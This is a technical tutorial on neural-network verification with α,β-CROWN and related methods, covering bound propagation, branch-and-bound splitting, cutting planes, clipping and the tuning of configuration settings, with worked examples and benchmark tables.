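Most of the computation also goes into the hidden limits. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, each with a lower and an upper limit, so the verifier needs 600 hidden limits to compute one limit on the output. For a network with L layers of d neurons each, passing one row of coefficients back to the input takes about Ld² multiplications. Doing this for every hidden neuron takes about L²d³/2, which is Ld/2 times as many. For six layers of 50 neurons, that is 150 times as many.

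For small networks, computing the hidden limits with a slower method can help. On fully connected networks for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues used 80 per cent of the allotted time to compute some of these limits by mixed-integer programming, an exact but slow technique, before splitting. They found that the tighter limits helped.

### α-CROWN

The lower line αz is valid for every α between 0 and 1, and each unstable neuron can have its own value. α-CROWN searches for values that make the final bound as tight as possible. In the example, the lower bound on y is

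y ≥ α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ = (α₁ + α₂)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂ ≥ −2·max(α₁, α₂)

With α₁ = α₂ = 1 the limit is −2, and with both at 0 it is exactly 0.

The search uses gradient ascent, the same kind of method that trains networks. At the starting values α₁ = 0.8 and α₂ = 0.5, the limit is −1.6. The limit depends only on the larger α, and rises by 2 for each unit that α falls. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next step lowers α₁ to 0.6 and raises the limit to −1.2. Three more steps give −1.0, −0.8 and −0.6. If a step takes an α outside the range from 0 to 1, the method moves it back to the nearer end.

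All of these limits are sound, because each comes from valid lines. Stopping after four steps gives −0.6 instead of 0, which is looser but still enough to prove y > −0.7. The search can therefore stop as soon as the bound proves the property, even if it hasn't converged.

The best slope can also lie strictly between 0 and 1. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced this optimisation into complete verification, uses the example of a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. The true output is 0. Intervals give a lower limit of −1, and so does CROWN with α = 0 or α = 1. With α = 0.5 the limit is −0.5. No α gives a tighter limit, because CROWN relaxes the two identical neurons separately.

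Optimising α doesn't improve every bound. When the verifier tries to prove y < 2.5, both neurons use their upper lines, so α doesn't appear and the limit stays at 3. Linear programming doesn't help either. It can use the upper line and both extreme lower lines, 0 and z, at once, but Wang and colleagues proved that α-CROWN with the best slopes reaches the same bound if the hidden limits are fixed. The verifier has to split the query to prove y < 2.5.

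α-CROWN can do better than the linear program when it also improves the hidden limits. They come from the same backward procedure, so they depend on α too, and the gradients can pass through them. A neuron that computes ReLU(y + 0.5), for example, is unstable if the lower limit on y is −2, but stable if better slopes raise that limit to 0. A linear program has to take the hidden limits as given, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot, the linear program starts well ahead of CROWN with its default slopes, but α-CROWN soon overtakes it. A new linear program built on the improved hidden limits is then only slightly tighter. (Their equation for the lower bound has a minimum over α, which is a misprint for a maximum.)

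Xu and colleagues also measured what the optimisation contributes to a complete verifier. They compared it with BaBSR, a verifier that solves a linear program for each subproblem, on networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. These are the average times per query in seconds:

| Method | Base network, easy queries | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 522 | 2,855 |
| CROWN with fixed slopes, many subproblems at once | 587 | 2,999 |
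| α-CROWN, one subproblem at a time | 94 | 287 |
| α-CROWN, many subproblems at once | 12 | 82 |

Computing many loose bounds in parallel on a GPU was no faster than solving the linear programs. The GPU helped only once the bounds were tight enough for each split to make progress.

### General computation graphs

The derivation so far assumes that layers form a chain. Many networks have skip connections, and in control problems the function to bound also contains a model of the physical system. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to arbitrary computation graphs, in which each node is an operation and each edge passes a result to the next. The paper's library, auto_LiRPA, computes the bounds inside α,β-CROWN. LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, the general name for methods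 like CROWN.

The library starts with a coefficient of 1 on the output node and 0 everywhere else. It then takes one node at a time, replaces it with linear bounds in terms of its inputs, and adds the resulting coefficients to any that those inputs already have. If a node feeds several others, the library processes all of those first, using a counter for each node to track when they are done. The procedure ends when only input nodes have coefficients. The final bound is sound if the linear bounds for each operation are sound.

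Linear bound propagation handles skip connections by adding the coefficients from each path. For example, take x − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. The direct path contributes x and the path through the ReLU contributes −(x + 1)/2, which add up to x/2 − 1/2. This gives a lower limit of −1, which is exact, while interval arithmetic gives −2.

Bound propagation also has a forward mode, which starts at the input and computes linear bounds for each node in turn. It bounds all hidden neurons in one pass, but the matrix at each node has a column for every input, so it suits networks with few inputs. Its bounds can also be looser than the backward mode's. For example, in h − h, where h is the output of a ReLU, the backward mode adds the coefficients to get 0 and never has to relax h. The forward mode has already replaced h with separate upper and lower lines, which don't cancel.

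Bound propagation also works on input regions other than boxes. If the region consists of all points within a distance ε of x₀ in some p-norm, the minimum of a·x is a·x₀ − ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For text in which words may be replaced by synonyms, Xu, Shi and colleagues find the minimum by dynamic programming. The library can also bound derivatives, which continuous-time stability proofs need. It extends the graph with nodes that compute the gradient by the chain rule, then bounds them like any others.

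### Where the bounds become loose

Each nonlinear operation needs its own pair of linear bounds. For example, where the sine curve bends downwards, a tangent lies above it and the straight line between its end points lies below it. The bounds get looser as the operation's input range widens.

Products are particularly sensitive to this. One of the standard lower bounds that Li and colleagues give for xy, with lower limits l_x and l_y, is

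xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y

The error is (x − l_x)(y − l_y). If both factors range from −1 to 1, the error reaches 4 at the corner (1, 1), where the bound gives −3 and the true product is 1. Halving both ranges divides the largest error by four. The attention layers of transformers and many physical models multiply two quantities that both depend on the input.

Softmax involves several nonlinear steps: it takes exponentials, adds them up and divides by the sum. With two scores between −1 and 1, the true probability of the first class lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If a program bounds each step by intervals, the numerator lies between 0.37 and 2.72 and the sum between 0.74 and 5.44, so the upper bound on the probability is 3.69. Linear bounds keep some of the connection between numerator and sum, but every step still adds an error. Users can remove a softmax at the end of a classifier for a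 robustness query, but not one inside an attention layer, where the network multiplies the result by another uncertain quantity.

In deep networks the errors build up, because loose limits in one layer lead to loose lines and then to looser limits in the next. How bad this gets depends heavily on how the network was trained. Wang and colleagues measured the percentage of test images for which they could prove a correct and robust classification:

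| Network | CROWN alone | With optimisation and splitting | Highest possible, given successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, adversarial training | 1.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, adversarial training | 21.5 | 46.5 | 65.0 |
| MNIST, fully connected, "5 × 100" | 16.0 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
| CIFAR-10, residual network | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to attacks but does not tighten its bounds. On the first network, CROWN proved almost none of the images robust, although at least 70.5 per cent were. On the residual network, it came within a percentage point of the maximum. A low score from bound propagation alone is therefore poor evidence that a network is not robust.

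### The settings

α,β-CROWN reads its settings from a configuration file. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the reference page for MATLAB's 2026 interface to the tool, lists most of them with their defaults. Before changing any, it is worth checking how many queries tighter bounds could settle. In an example on that page, 20 images of digits go through an attack and then plain CROWN without splitting. The result is 4 verified, 13 violated and 3 unproven, so better bounds could matter for only three images.

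| Setting | Default | Symptom | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation method | Depends on the chosen algorithm | The first bounds take up most of the time limit | Use a cheaper method |
| α iterations | 100 | The bound is near zero and still rising at the end | Increase |
| α learning rate | 0.1 | The bound jumps up and down | Lower |
| Shared α | Off | Memory runs out during α-CROWN | Turn on |
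| Hidden limits | Fixed during optimisation (auto_LiRPA) | The bound has stopped improving but is still negative | Optimise them too |
| Batch size | 64 | Memory is mostly free during splitting, or runs out | Raise or lower |

The propagation method trades time per bound against tightness. The options include `ibp`, `crown`, `alpha-crown` and `crown-ibp`, which computes the hidden limits by intervals and only the final bound backwards, as in the middle row of the table for v. Tighter isn't always better, because a tool that splits a query can often make up for loose bounds by checking more pieces. The ACAS Xu configuration that MathWorks reproduces from the α,β-CROWN developers turns off the initial bounding stage and uses cheap settings throughout:

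```
general:
  enable_incomplete_verification: False
solver:
  batch_size: 1000
  bound_prop_method: crown
  alpha-crown:
    iteration: 10
    share_alphas: True
```

This suits a network with five inputs, where the tool can split the input box into small pieces. An image has thousands of inputs, so splitting the box is impractical and good initial bounds matter much more.

More α iterations take proportionally more time, and most of the gain usually comes early. *Fast and Complete* used 100 iterations for the initial bound and 10 for each subproblem, stopping sooner if the bound became positive or no longer improved. The learning rate shrinks by 2 per cent at each iteration, to 13 per cent of its starting value after 100 iterations and 0.2 per cent after 300, so later iterations barely change α. MathWorks therefore recommends a decay factor of 0.99 instead of 0.98 for longer runs.

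A learning rate that is too high wastes steps but rarely ruins the result, because by default the library keeps the best bound from the second half of the run. Users who call the library directly get different defaults from the verifier's. According to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, the library's default learning rate for α is 0.5, which is large for a number that has to stay between 0 and 1.

The library starts each slope at 0 or 1, whichever should give the tighter relaxation. The area between the two lines is smaller with α = 1 if u is greater than −l, and with α = 0 if u is less than −l. The documentation describes a test of whether the upper line's slope exceeds one, but that slope, u/(u − l), is always below one for an unstable neuron, so the threshold should presumably be one half.

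Sharing α saves memory but loosens the bounds somewhat. Without sharing, each bound on a hidden neuron can have its own set of slopes for all the earlier layers, so the number of variables grows quickly. If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, the hidden neurons' bounds would use 75,000 slopes, compared with 1,500 when each layer has one shared set. The final output keeps its own slopes in either case.

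α-CROWN can produce tighter bounds than a linear program only if it also optimises the intermediate-layer bounds. By default, auto_LiRPA holds these fixed and optimises only the last layer's bounds. Setting `fix_intermediate_layer_bounds` to false optimises them jointly, but every step then takes more computation. Recomputing all the intermediate-layer bounds for every subproblem would also repeat the slowest part of the calculation.

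Batch size is the number of subproblems that the graphics processor handles at once. A larger batch uses the processor better until memory runs out. Xu and colleagues used 200 to 400 on a card from 2017, and the ACAS Xu file uses 1,000 for its much smaller networks. If memory runs out before any splitting, reducing the batch size does not help, because there is still only one problem. The cause is then usually the matrices used to bound the hidden neurons. Bounding a layer of 32,768 neurons in terms of another of the same size takes a matrix with about a billion entries, or 4.3 gigabytes.

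Several other settings address this case. A separate batch size for CROWN limits how much of the calculation runs at once. MathWorks prints the default as 109, which is probably 10⁹ with the superscript lost and would mean there is effectively no limit. For convolutional networks, the default `patches` mode is more efficient than `matrix`, but it doesn't support every architecture. With many classes, the tool optimises α for at most 32 competing labels at a time, so the 99 alternatives of a CIFAR-100 query take four rounds. Users can lower that number to save memory, or set the tool to skip α optimisation for labels that plain CROWN has already ruled out.

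## How does branch-and-bound complete a proof, and how is it tuned?

For the two-neuron network, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, CROWN alone proves y ≤ 3 but not the property y < 2.5. Branch-and-bound proves the property by splitting the query into two subproblems that together cover it, then bounding each one. If a bound proves the property for a subproblem, that subproblem becomes a leaf of the search tree. The verifier splits the others again until only leaves remain.

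### The example, split two ways

α,β-CROWN can split on neurons or on inputs. Splitting on z₁ gives one subproblem with z₁ ≤ 0, where the first ReLU is zero, and one with z₁ ≥ 0, where it equals z₁. In both cases the neuron is now linear and needs no relaxation.

| Subproblem | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 | proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 | 3 | split again |
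| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 | proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | proved |

Splitting on x₁ leaves both neurons unstable but narrows their limits. For x₁ between −1 and 0, neither z₁ nor z₂ can exceed 1, so the upper line drops from z/2 + 1 to (z + 2)/3.

| Range of x₁ | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | (2x₁ + 4)/3 | 4/3 | proved |
| 0 to 1 | 4(x₁ + 1)/3 | 8/3 | split again |
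| 0 to 0.5 | 1.2(x₁ + 1) | 1.8 | proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.6x₁ + 0.8 | 2.4 | proved |

Both proofs have three leaves, but the neuron-splitting proof is stronger because its leaves prove y < c for every c above 2. Input splitting needs thinner slices as c approaches 2. To prove y < 2.001 by splitting x₁ alone, the last slice would have to be about 0.001 wide.

If the search runs out of time, the worst bound among the current subproblems is still valid for the whole query. After the first input split, for example, the verifier has already proved y ≤ 8/3. Wang and colleagues stop their complete verifier early and use it as an incomplete one.

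### Inputs or neurons?

The kind of split to use usually depends on the number of inputs. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once gives 32 boxes, while doing the same to the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR image would give about 10⁹²⁵.

With few inputs, however, input splitting has two advantages. A smaller box tightens the bounds on every hidden neuron, and the method works the same way whether the function contains ReLUs, sines or products. Neuron splitting usually leaves the bounds on other hidden neurons unchanged because recomputing them is slow. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this can take 10 seconds per subproblem.

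Unlike input splitting, neuron splitting is guaranteed to need at most 2ⁿ leaves for a ReLU network with n unstable neurons. Once the verifier has split all of them, no relaxation is left and the bounds can be exact. In practice it needs far fewer leaves, because most branches end early. Neuron splitting is the better choice for image classifiers, and input splitting for ACAS Xu and most control problems. If a network has few inputs and few unstable neurons, both are worth trying on a few queries.

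### How β-CROWN uses the split constraint

A neuron split adds a constraint, such as z₁ ≤ 0. Plain CROWN uses the constraint to make that neuron linear, but it still takes the worst case over the whole input box, including inputs that violate the constraint. β-CROWN adds the constraint to the bound with a multiplier, β.

Suppose that a branch has the upper bound x₁ + 0.5x₂ and the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Inside the branch, x₁ + x₂ is never positive, so subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) cannot lower the expression as long as β ≥ 0. Therefore

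x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ (1 − β)x₁ + (0.5 − β)x₂ ≤ |1 − β| + |0.5 − β|

With β = 0, the limit is 1.5, the same as without the constraint. With β = 0.5, the limit is 0.5, which is exact because the input (1, −1) satisfies the constraint and attains that value. With β = 2, the limit is 2.5, which is sound but looser than the limit without the constraint.

Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the tool can optimize β by gradient steps and stop at any time, as it does for the slopes in α-CROWN. In a deep network, it adds the β term when the backward pass reaches the split neuron's layer, then continues towards the input. With the best α and β, the bound again matches that of a linear program, which now includes all the split constraints.

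The multipliers also detect empty branches. Suppose that the verifier has split x₁ + x₂ to be at most 0, and another neuron, x₁ + x₂ − 1, to be at least 0. No input satisfies both. Giving both constraints the same multiplier β changes an upper bound g(x) to

g(x) − β(x₁ + x₂) + β(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = g(x) − β

which falls without limit as β grows, so the verifier can discard the branch. Plain CROWN cannot detect such contradictions, and a verifier built on it needs a linear programming solver to be complete.

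During splitting, the tool optimises α and β together. MathWorks lists defaults of 50 iterations and learning rates of 0.05 for β and 0.01 for α. The lower rate for α makes sense if each subproblem starts from slopes the tool has already optimised.

The constraint doesn't always lower the limit. In the two-neuron example, the branch z₁ ≥ 0 has its worst case at (1, 1), which satisfies the constraint, so no β brings the limit below 3 and the verifier has to split again.

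### Choosing where to split

A bad split can double the work without bringing the proof any closer. In the example, splitting on x₂ first gives a limit of 8/3 in both halves. Both then need another split, so the proof has at least four leaves instead of three.

BaBSR is a fast rule for choosing a neuron. It estimates how much each split would improve the final bound without computing the new bound. Its main ingredient is the neuron's relaxation error, −ul/(u − l), times its coefficient in the bound, because a split removes that term. (The older verifier of the same name introduced the rule.)

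FSB (filtered smart branching) uses BaBSR only to shortlist candidate splits. It then runs bound propagation on both halves of each candidate split and picks the one with the best result. With three candidates, this takes six extra bound computations per decision. α,β-CROWN defaults to three candidates and a variant called `kfsb`, which MathWorks describes as a balance between the accuracy of `fsb` and the speed of `babsr`.

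The tool also combines the results for the two halves into one score. By default it uses the worse half (`min`), but MathWorks notes that the better half (`max`) can work better on some models. For example, splitting on x₁ gives limits of 4/3 and 8/3, while splitting on x₂ gives 8/3 for both halves. Using `min` scores the two splits equally, while using `max` favors x₁, which is the right choice.

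Wang and colleagues compared complete verifiers on 100 queries for a CIFAR-10 network, with a one-hour limit per query. They took the other tools' figures from those tools' papers, so the hardware differs.

| Method | Average time (s) | Average subproblems | Timeouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with linear programming | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36 |
| *Fast and Complete*, no split constraints | 695 | 119,523 | 17 |
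| β-CROWN with BaBSR | 226 | 509,609 | 6 |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 | 208,018 | 3 |

Replacing BaBSR with FSB more than halved the number of subproblems and nearly halved the time. The linear programming method had by far the fewest subproblems, but it processed less than 0.5 a second, compared with about 1,800 a second for β-CROWN with FSB. Subproblem counts are therefore a fair measure of progress only between runs that use the same bounding method.

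### Lookahead branching

FSB looks one split ahead. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, look two splits ahead, but only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice affects everything below it. In α,β-CROWN their method works as follows:

1. BaBSR selects 15 candidate neurons.
2. The tool splits on each candidate, computes new bounds, splits each half once more on a neuron that a fast rule selects, and computes bounds again.
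3. It scores each candidate by S₀ + λ·S⁺S⁻/(S⁺ + S⁻ + 1), where S₀ measures the immediate improvement, S⁺ and S⁻ the later improvement in the two halves, and λ is 0.5.
4. It makes the split with the best score. After five rounds it changes to FSB.

The fraction in the score favours balanced splits. It is about 2.3 when the two halves score 5 and 5, but about 0.8 when they score 9 and 1. One decision takes about 90 bound computations, because each of the 15 candidates produces two halves and four quarters.

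Lookahead improves α,β-CROWN modestly. On six image networks, counting only UNSAT queries that needed splitting, α,β-CROWN solved 413 queries with lookahead and 411 without, and average times fell by 8 to 22 per cent. These percentages are calculated from the paper's average times, which do not match its speedup column row by row. Using one or ten rounds of lookahead instead of five hardly changed the number solved.

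Marabou sometimes gained more. On the NAP benchmark, whose properties concern patterns of active neurons, adding lookahead to the basic rule BaBSR raised the number of solved queries from 30 to 47 out of 235. This is the 57 per cent improvement in the paper's abstract, but it depends on the settings. In the paper's ablation, changing the lookahead depth from 5 to 4 or 6 reduced the number solved from 47 to 36. On some MNIST networks, Marabou solved slightly fewer queries with lookahead than without it.

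Lookahead also saves time only on hard queries. It slowed an easy NAP query from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, because the lookahead itself took 2.17 seconds. It cut the time for a hard query from NN4Sys, the benchmark with the database index, from 538 to 66 seconds.

Trial splits can settle other neurons as well. If a neuron is on in both halves of a trial split, it is on throughout the region that was split, because the halves cover that region. Davis and colleagues used this deduction in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where they considered it unsound because CROWN's bounds can loosen when the limits on hidden neurons tighten. That objection seems mistaken, since looser bounds may settle fewer neurons but remain valid. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026), a follow-up from the same month, proves the deduction sound for any sound bounding method and applies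 it to both tools.

### Mixed-integer programming and cutting planes

An exact alternative for small networks describes each unstable ReLU with a variable r that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For a neuron with input z, output h and limits l and u, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·r, h ≤ z − l(1 − r)

The constraints force h = z when r = 1 and h = 0 when r = 0. A mixed-integer programming solver such as Gurobi can then search over the values of r with its own general-purpose branch-and-bound. If r may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints become the familiar relaxation, including the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l).

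This option scales poorly. On the CIFAR-10 queries in the table above, a mixed-integer method called MIPplanet timed out on 68 per cent. The option is still useful for tightening the bounds on hidden neurons in small, fully connected networks before the main search, as Wang and colleagues did for MNIST.

Cutting planes bring some of the strength of mixed-integer solvers into bound propagation. A cutting plane, or cut, is an additional linear inequality that every possible counterexample must satisfy. GCP-CROWN extends β-CROWN by giving each cut its own multiplier, as β-CROWN does for each split constraint. It can take its cuts from a mixed-integer solver, but that becomes impractical for large networks.

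BICCOS, also part of α,β-CROWN, derives cuts from the search itself. Suppose that the verifier has finished a branch in which neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off. No counterexample can have that combination, so

r₁ + r₂ − r₃ ≤ 1

holds for all counterexamples. The excluded combination would give 2, while every other combination gives at most 1. The cut then applies throughout the tree, including places where the verifier has not yet split these neurons.

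In the two-neuron example, the finished branch z₁ ≤ 0 gives the cut r₁ ≥ 1, so any counterexample must have the first neuron on. By symmetry, the branch z₂ ≤ 0 has the same limit of 2 and gives the cut r₂ ≥ 1. The only remaining case has both neurons on, and there y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

Cuts with fewer neurons are stronger, because a cut with k neurons excludes one in 2ᵏ combinations of their states. BICCOS therefore tries to remove neurons that did not matter to the proof. According to its abstract, as reproduced by the paper index Wizwand, it scores each neuron's influence and searches several trees to find more cuts, yielding hundreds of useful ones.

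Davis and Wu shorten the cuts further. Before the search, their method switches each unstable neuron on and then off, and records which other neurons each setting forces on or off. If switching neuron 1 on forces neuron 2 on, a cut that contains both can drop neuron 2. In α,β-CROWN, the method raised the number of proved queries from 405 to 414 over four image benchmarks. On one benchmark, the average number of subproblems fell from 9,096 to 2,652, but the average proof time fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds.

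### Clip-and-Verify

When a bound failed to prove a subproblem, older versions of the tool discarded the bound and split again, even though it might have settled part of the subproblem. In the example, CROWN's first bound is y ≤ x₁ + 2, which is below 2.5 wherever x₁ is below 0.5, so a counterexample could exist only where x₁ is at least 0.5. On that smaller box, the upper bound on y is 2.4, which completes the proof without a search tree.

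Zhou and colleagues call this clipping. Their method, Clip-and-Verify, splits a subproblem and then clips both halves. In this example, clipping eliminates the half with x₁ ≤ 0 and shrinks the other to 0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1. The constraints can also come from neuron splits, since bound propagation turns a condition such as z ≥ 0 into a linear condition on the input.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box and then recomputes the limits of the hidden neurons from linear bounds that the tool has already stored. For a constraint a·x + c ≤ 0 with aᵢ > 0, the new upper limit on xᵢ is

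(−c − m)/aᵢ

where m is the smallest value that the other terms aⱼxⱼ can have together. If aᵢ is negative, the same formula gives a new lower limit. In the network where a full recomputation takes 10 seconds, this update takes 0.3.

A box cannot represent every constraint. Under x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, each input can still take any value from −1 to 1, so relaxed clipping changes nothing and the upper bound on x₁ + 0.5x₂ stays at 1.5. Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to each hidden neuron's bound through a multiplier β, as in β-CROWN, and lowers this bound to 0.5. With one constraint, it needs no gradient steps because |1 − β| + |0.5 − β| is piecewise linear and reaches its minimum at a corner, which the method can find by sorting the corners β = 0.5 and β = 1. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

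The paper gives subproblem counts for three benchmarks with input splitting: ACAS Xu, NN4Sys, and lsnc (stability of neural controllers). In this table, relaxed clipping includes the reordering that puts splitting before clipping.

| Benchmark | Clipping | Subproblems | Time for proofs (s) | Queries proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | none | 7,154,387 | 281 | 138 |
| ACAS Xu | relaxed | 2,557,715 | 150 | 139 |
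| ACAS Xu | complete | 1,533,068 | 169 | 139 |
| lsnc | none | 142,293,985 | 115 | 40 |
| lsnc | relaxed | 66,412,652 | 98 | 40 |
| lsnc | complete | 5,334,421 | 84 | 40 |
| NN4Sys | none | 4,440,252 | 1,581 | 194 |
| NN4Sys | relaxed | 2,300,894 | 1,166 | 194 |
| NN4Sys | complete | 2,141,288 | 2,846 | 194 |

Complete clipping always gave the fewest subproblems but was the fastest method only on lsnc. On NN4Sys it halved the count, but each subproblem took nearly four times as long, so the total time rose by 80 per cent. Tighter bounds save time only if they reduce the number of subproblems by a larger factor than they increase the time per subproblem. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on all three benchmarks and is the safer starting point.

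On the hardest problems, the tool may finish a proof only with complete clipping. The largest of three control problems was a quadrotor flying in two dimensions. On this problem, the tool timed out after three days both without clipping and with relaxed clipping, but with complete clipping it finished in 29 hours, after about 1.5 billion subproblems.

Cuts and clipping also work together. These are the percentages of images that Zhou and colleagues could prove robust with neuron splitting:

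| Network or benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN, solver cuts | BICCOS | BICCOS and clipping | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional ("CNN-B-Adv") | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| oval22 (CIFAR-10) | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | not reported | 60.5 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | not reported | 69.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

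Cuts made most of the difference on the smaller networks, and clipping did on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-100 a wide gap remains.

### Splitting other nonlinear functions

The natural place to split a ReLU is zero, because the function is linear on each side. Sines, sigmoids and products have no point that splits them into linear pieces. GenBaB, which the auto_LiRPA documentation lists as the counterpart of β-CROWN for general nonlinear functions, allows splits at points other than zero and into more than two pieces.

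Such splits reduce the relaxation error but never remove it. For z², the upper line over an interval of width w connects the two ends of the curve and is too high by at most w²/4. Between −1 and 1 the error can reach 1, and after a split at 0 it is at most 0.25 on each side. Each further halving divides this maximum by four. If a network with such functions satisfies a property only narrowly, the verifier may therefore never complete the proof.

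By default, the tool splits each function into two pieces and chooses where to split with the `shortcut` rule. The `babsr-like` rule is faster but less accurate. MathWorks also lists a filter that tries out candidate splits, as `kfsb` does for ReLUs, but it is off by default. Clipping also works with these splits. On a vision transformer benchmark, clipping raised the share of proved queries from 59 to 61 per cent and halved the average time.

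### The ACAS Xu configuration, line by line

The cheap bounding settings for ACAS Xu are only part of the developers' configuration. The whole file, as it appears in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, also controls splitting and attacks:

```
general:
  enable_incomplete_verification: False
  loss_reduction_func: max
solver:
  batch_size: 1000
  bound_prop_method: crown
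  beta-crown:
    iteration: 10
  alpha-crown:
    iteration: 10
    share_alphas: True
bab:
  branching:
    method: naive
    candidates: 3
    input_split:
      enable: True
      enhanced_bound_prop_method: alpha-crown
      enhanced_bound_patience: 20
      enhanced_branching_method: sb
      attack_patience: 80
      sb_coeff_thresh: 0.01
attack:
  pgd_order: after
  pgd_restarts: 10000
```

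| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `enable_incomplete_verification` | Skips the attempt to prove the whole query with one bound, which seldom succeeds on a large box |
| `loss_reduction_func` | Sets how the tool combines several bounds into one number for optimisation; the default is their sum |
| `batch_size` | Bounds 1,000 boxes at once instead of the default 64 |
| `bound_prop_method` | Uses plain CROWN for each box, without optimising α |
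| `beta-crown: iteration` | Should have no effect here, because input splits create no neuron constraints |
| `alpha-crown: iteration`, `share_alphas` | Keep α-CROWN cheap once the tool changes to it |
| `method` | Halves the widest side of the box |
| `candidates` | Applies only to `fsb` and `kfsb`, so it has no effect here |
| `input_split: enable` | Splits inputs instead of neurons |
| `enhanced_bound_patience`, `enhanced_bound_prop_method` | Change to α-CROWN after 20 seconds |
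| `enhanced_branching_method` | Selects the rule `sb` for difficult queries, in place of `naive` |
| `sb_coeff_thresh` | Treats coefficients below 0.01 as 0.01 in that rule |
| `attack_patience` | Starts another attack after 80 seconds |
| `pgd_order` | Runs the first attack after the initial bounding stage, which is off here, so presumably just before splitting |
| `pgd_restarts` | Starts that attack from 10,000 random points instead of 64, which is affordable for such small networks |

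The rule `sb` scores each input by its effect on the bound and the width of its range. In the two-neuron example the bound is x₁ + 2, so x₁ has the coefficient 1 and x₂ has 0. Both ranges have width 2, so `naive` scores the inputs equally, but `sb` selects x₁. The threshold of 0.01 gives x₂ a small score, so the tool can still split it once the range of x₁ has become very narrow.

The file schedules the tool to start with many quick bounds, switch to tighter ones for queries still unresolved after 20 seconds, and run a second attack to look for a counterexample after 80. Both waiting times default to 10⁸ seconds, or about three years, so neither change happens unless the user sets them. (MathWorks' reference page shows the number as 108.) Zhou and colleagues used a limit of 120 seconds for ACAS Xu. A user with a 30-second limit should shorten the waiting times, or the second attack will never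 start.

These settings also assume normalised inputs. In raw units, the distance to the intruder spans about 60,000 feet and the angle spans 6.28 radians, so the rule `naive` would halve the distance 14 times before its range became narrower than the angle's. MathWorks therefore rescales the network and the inputs to match the competition's version before using the file. Its MATLAB version also replaces `max` with `min` in the second line, because its networks' outputs have the opposite sign.

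### Tuning from the log

Before changing anything, it helps to take a few queries that time out and read four things from each run, in this order:

1. The number of subproblems. If it is close to zero, the tool spent its time on the initial attack or the initial bounds, and the branching settings are irrelevant. If it is in the thousands or more, the next figure matters most.

2. The improvement in the worst bound with each level of splitting. Suppose that the bound has to rise from −0.5 to 0. At 0.05 per level, that takes 10 levels and at most 1,024 leaves. At 0.02 per level, it takes 25 levels and up to 34 million leaves. A different splitting rule is the first thing to try, such as more candidates, `fsb` instead of `kfsb`, or input splits if the network has few inputs. Clipping, cuts and more iterations come next. If the worst bound stays negative however small the subproblem becomes,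 the query may be SAT, and more attack restarts are a better use of the time.

3. Memory. This determines how far the batch size can rise, but a larger batch helps only if many subproblems are waiting.

4. The time per batch. If doubling the batch size doubles this time, the processor is already fully occupied and larger batches won't help. Reducing the iterations from 50 to 20 may then be faster overall, provided that the looser bounds don't increase the number of subproblems by more than they save on each one. At 0.05 seconds for a batch of 1,000, the 34 million leaves would take 28 minutes.

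Changing one setting at a time shows its effect, and fixing the random seed removes some of the noise. The queries should be hard, because the overhead of lookahead or complete clipping dominates on easy queries and makes a useful setting look harmful. Settings chosen on a few queries then need testing on others from the same benchmark, which also matters for fairness in competitions.

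## How does Marabou work, and when is it the better choice?

Marabou treats a query as a system of constraints, which makes it unusually flexible in what it can verify. However, it runs on CPUs and performs worse than α,β-CROWN on large networks.

### The two-neuron query as constraints

For the network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), call the outputs of the two ReLUs h₁ and h₂. The query whether y can reach 2.5 then consists of:

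- Equations: z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = h₁ + h₂
- Bounds: −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2.5
- ReLU constraints: h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

Without the ReLU constraints, this would be an ordinary linear programming problem.

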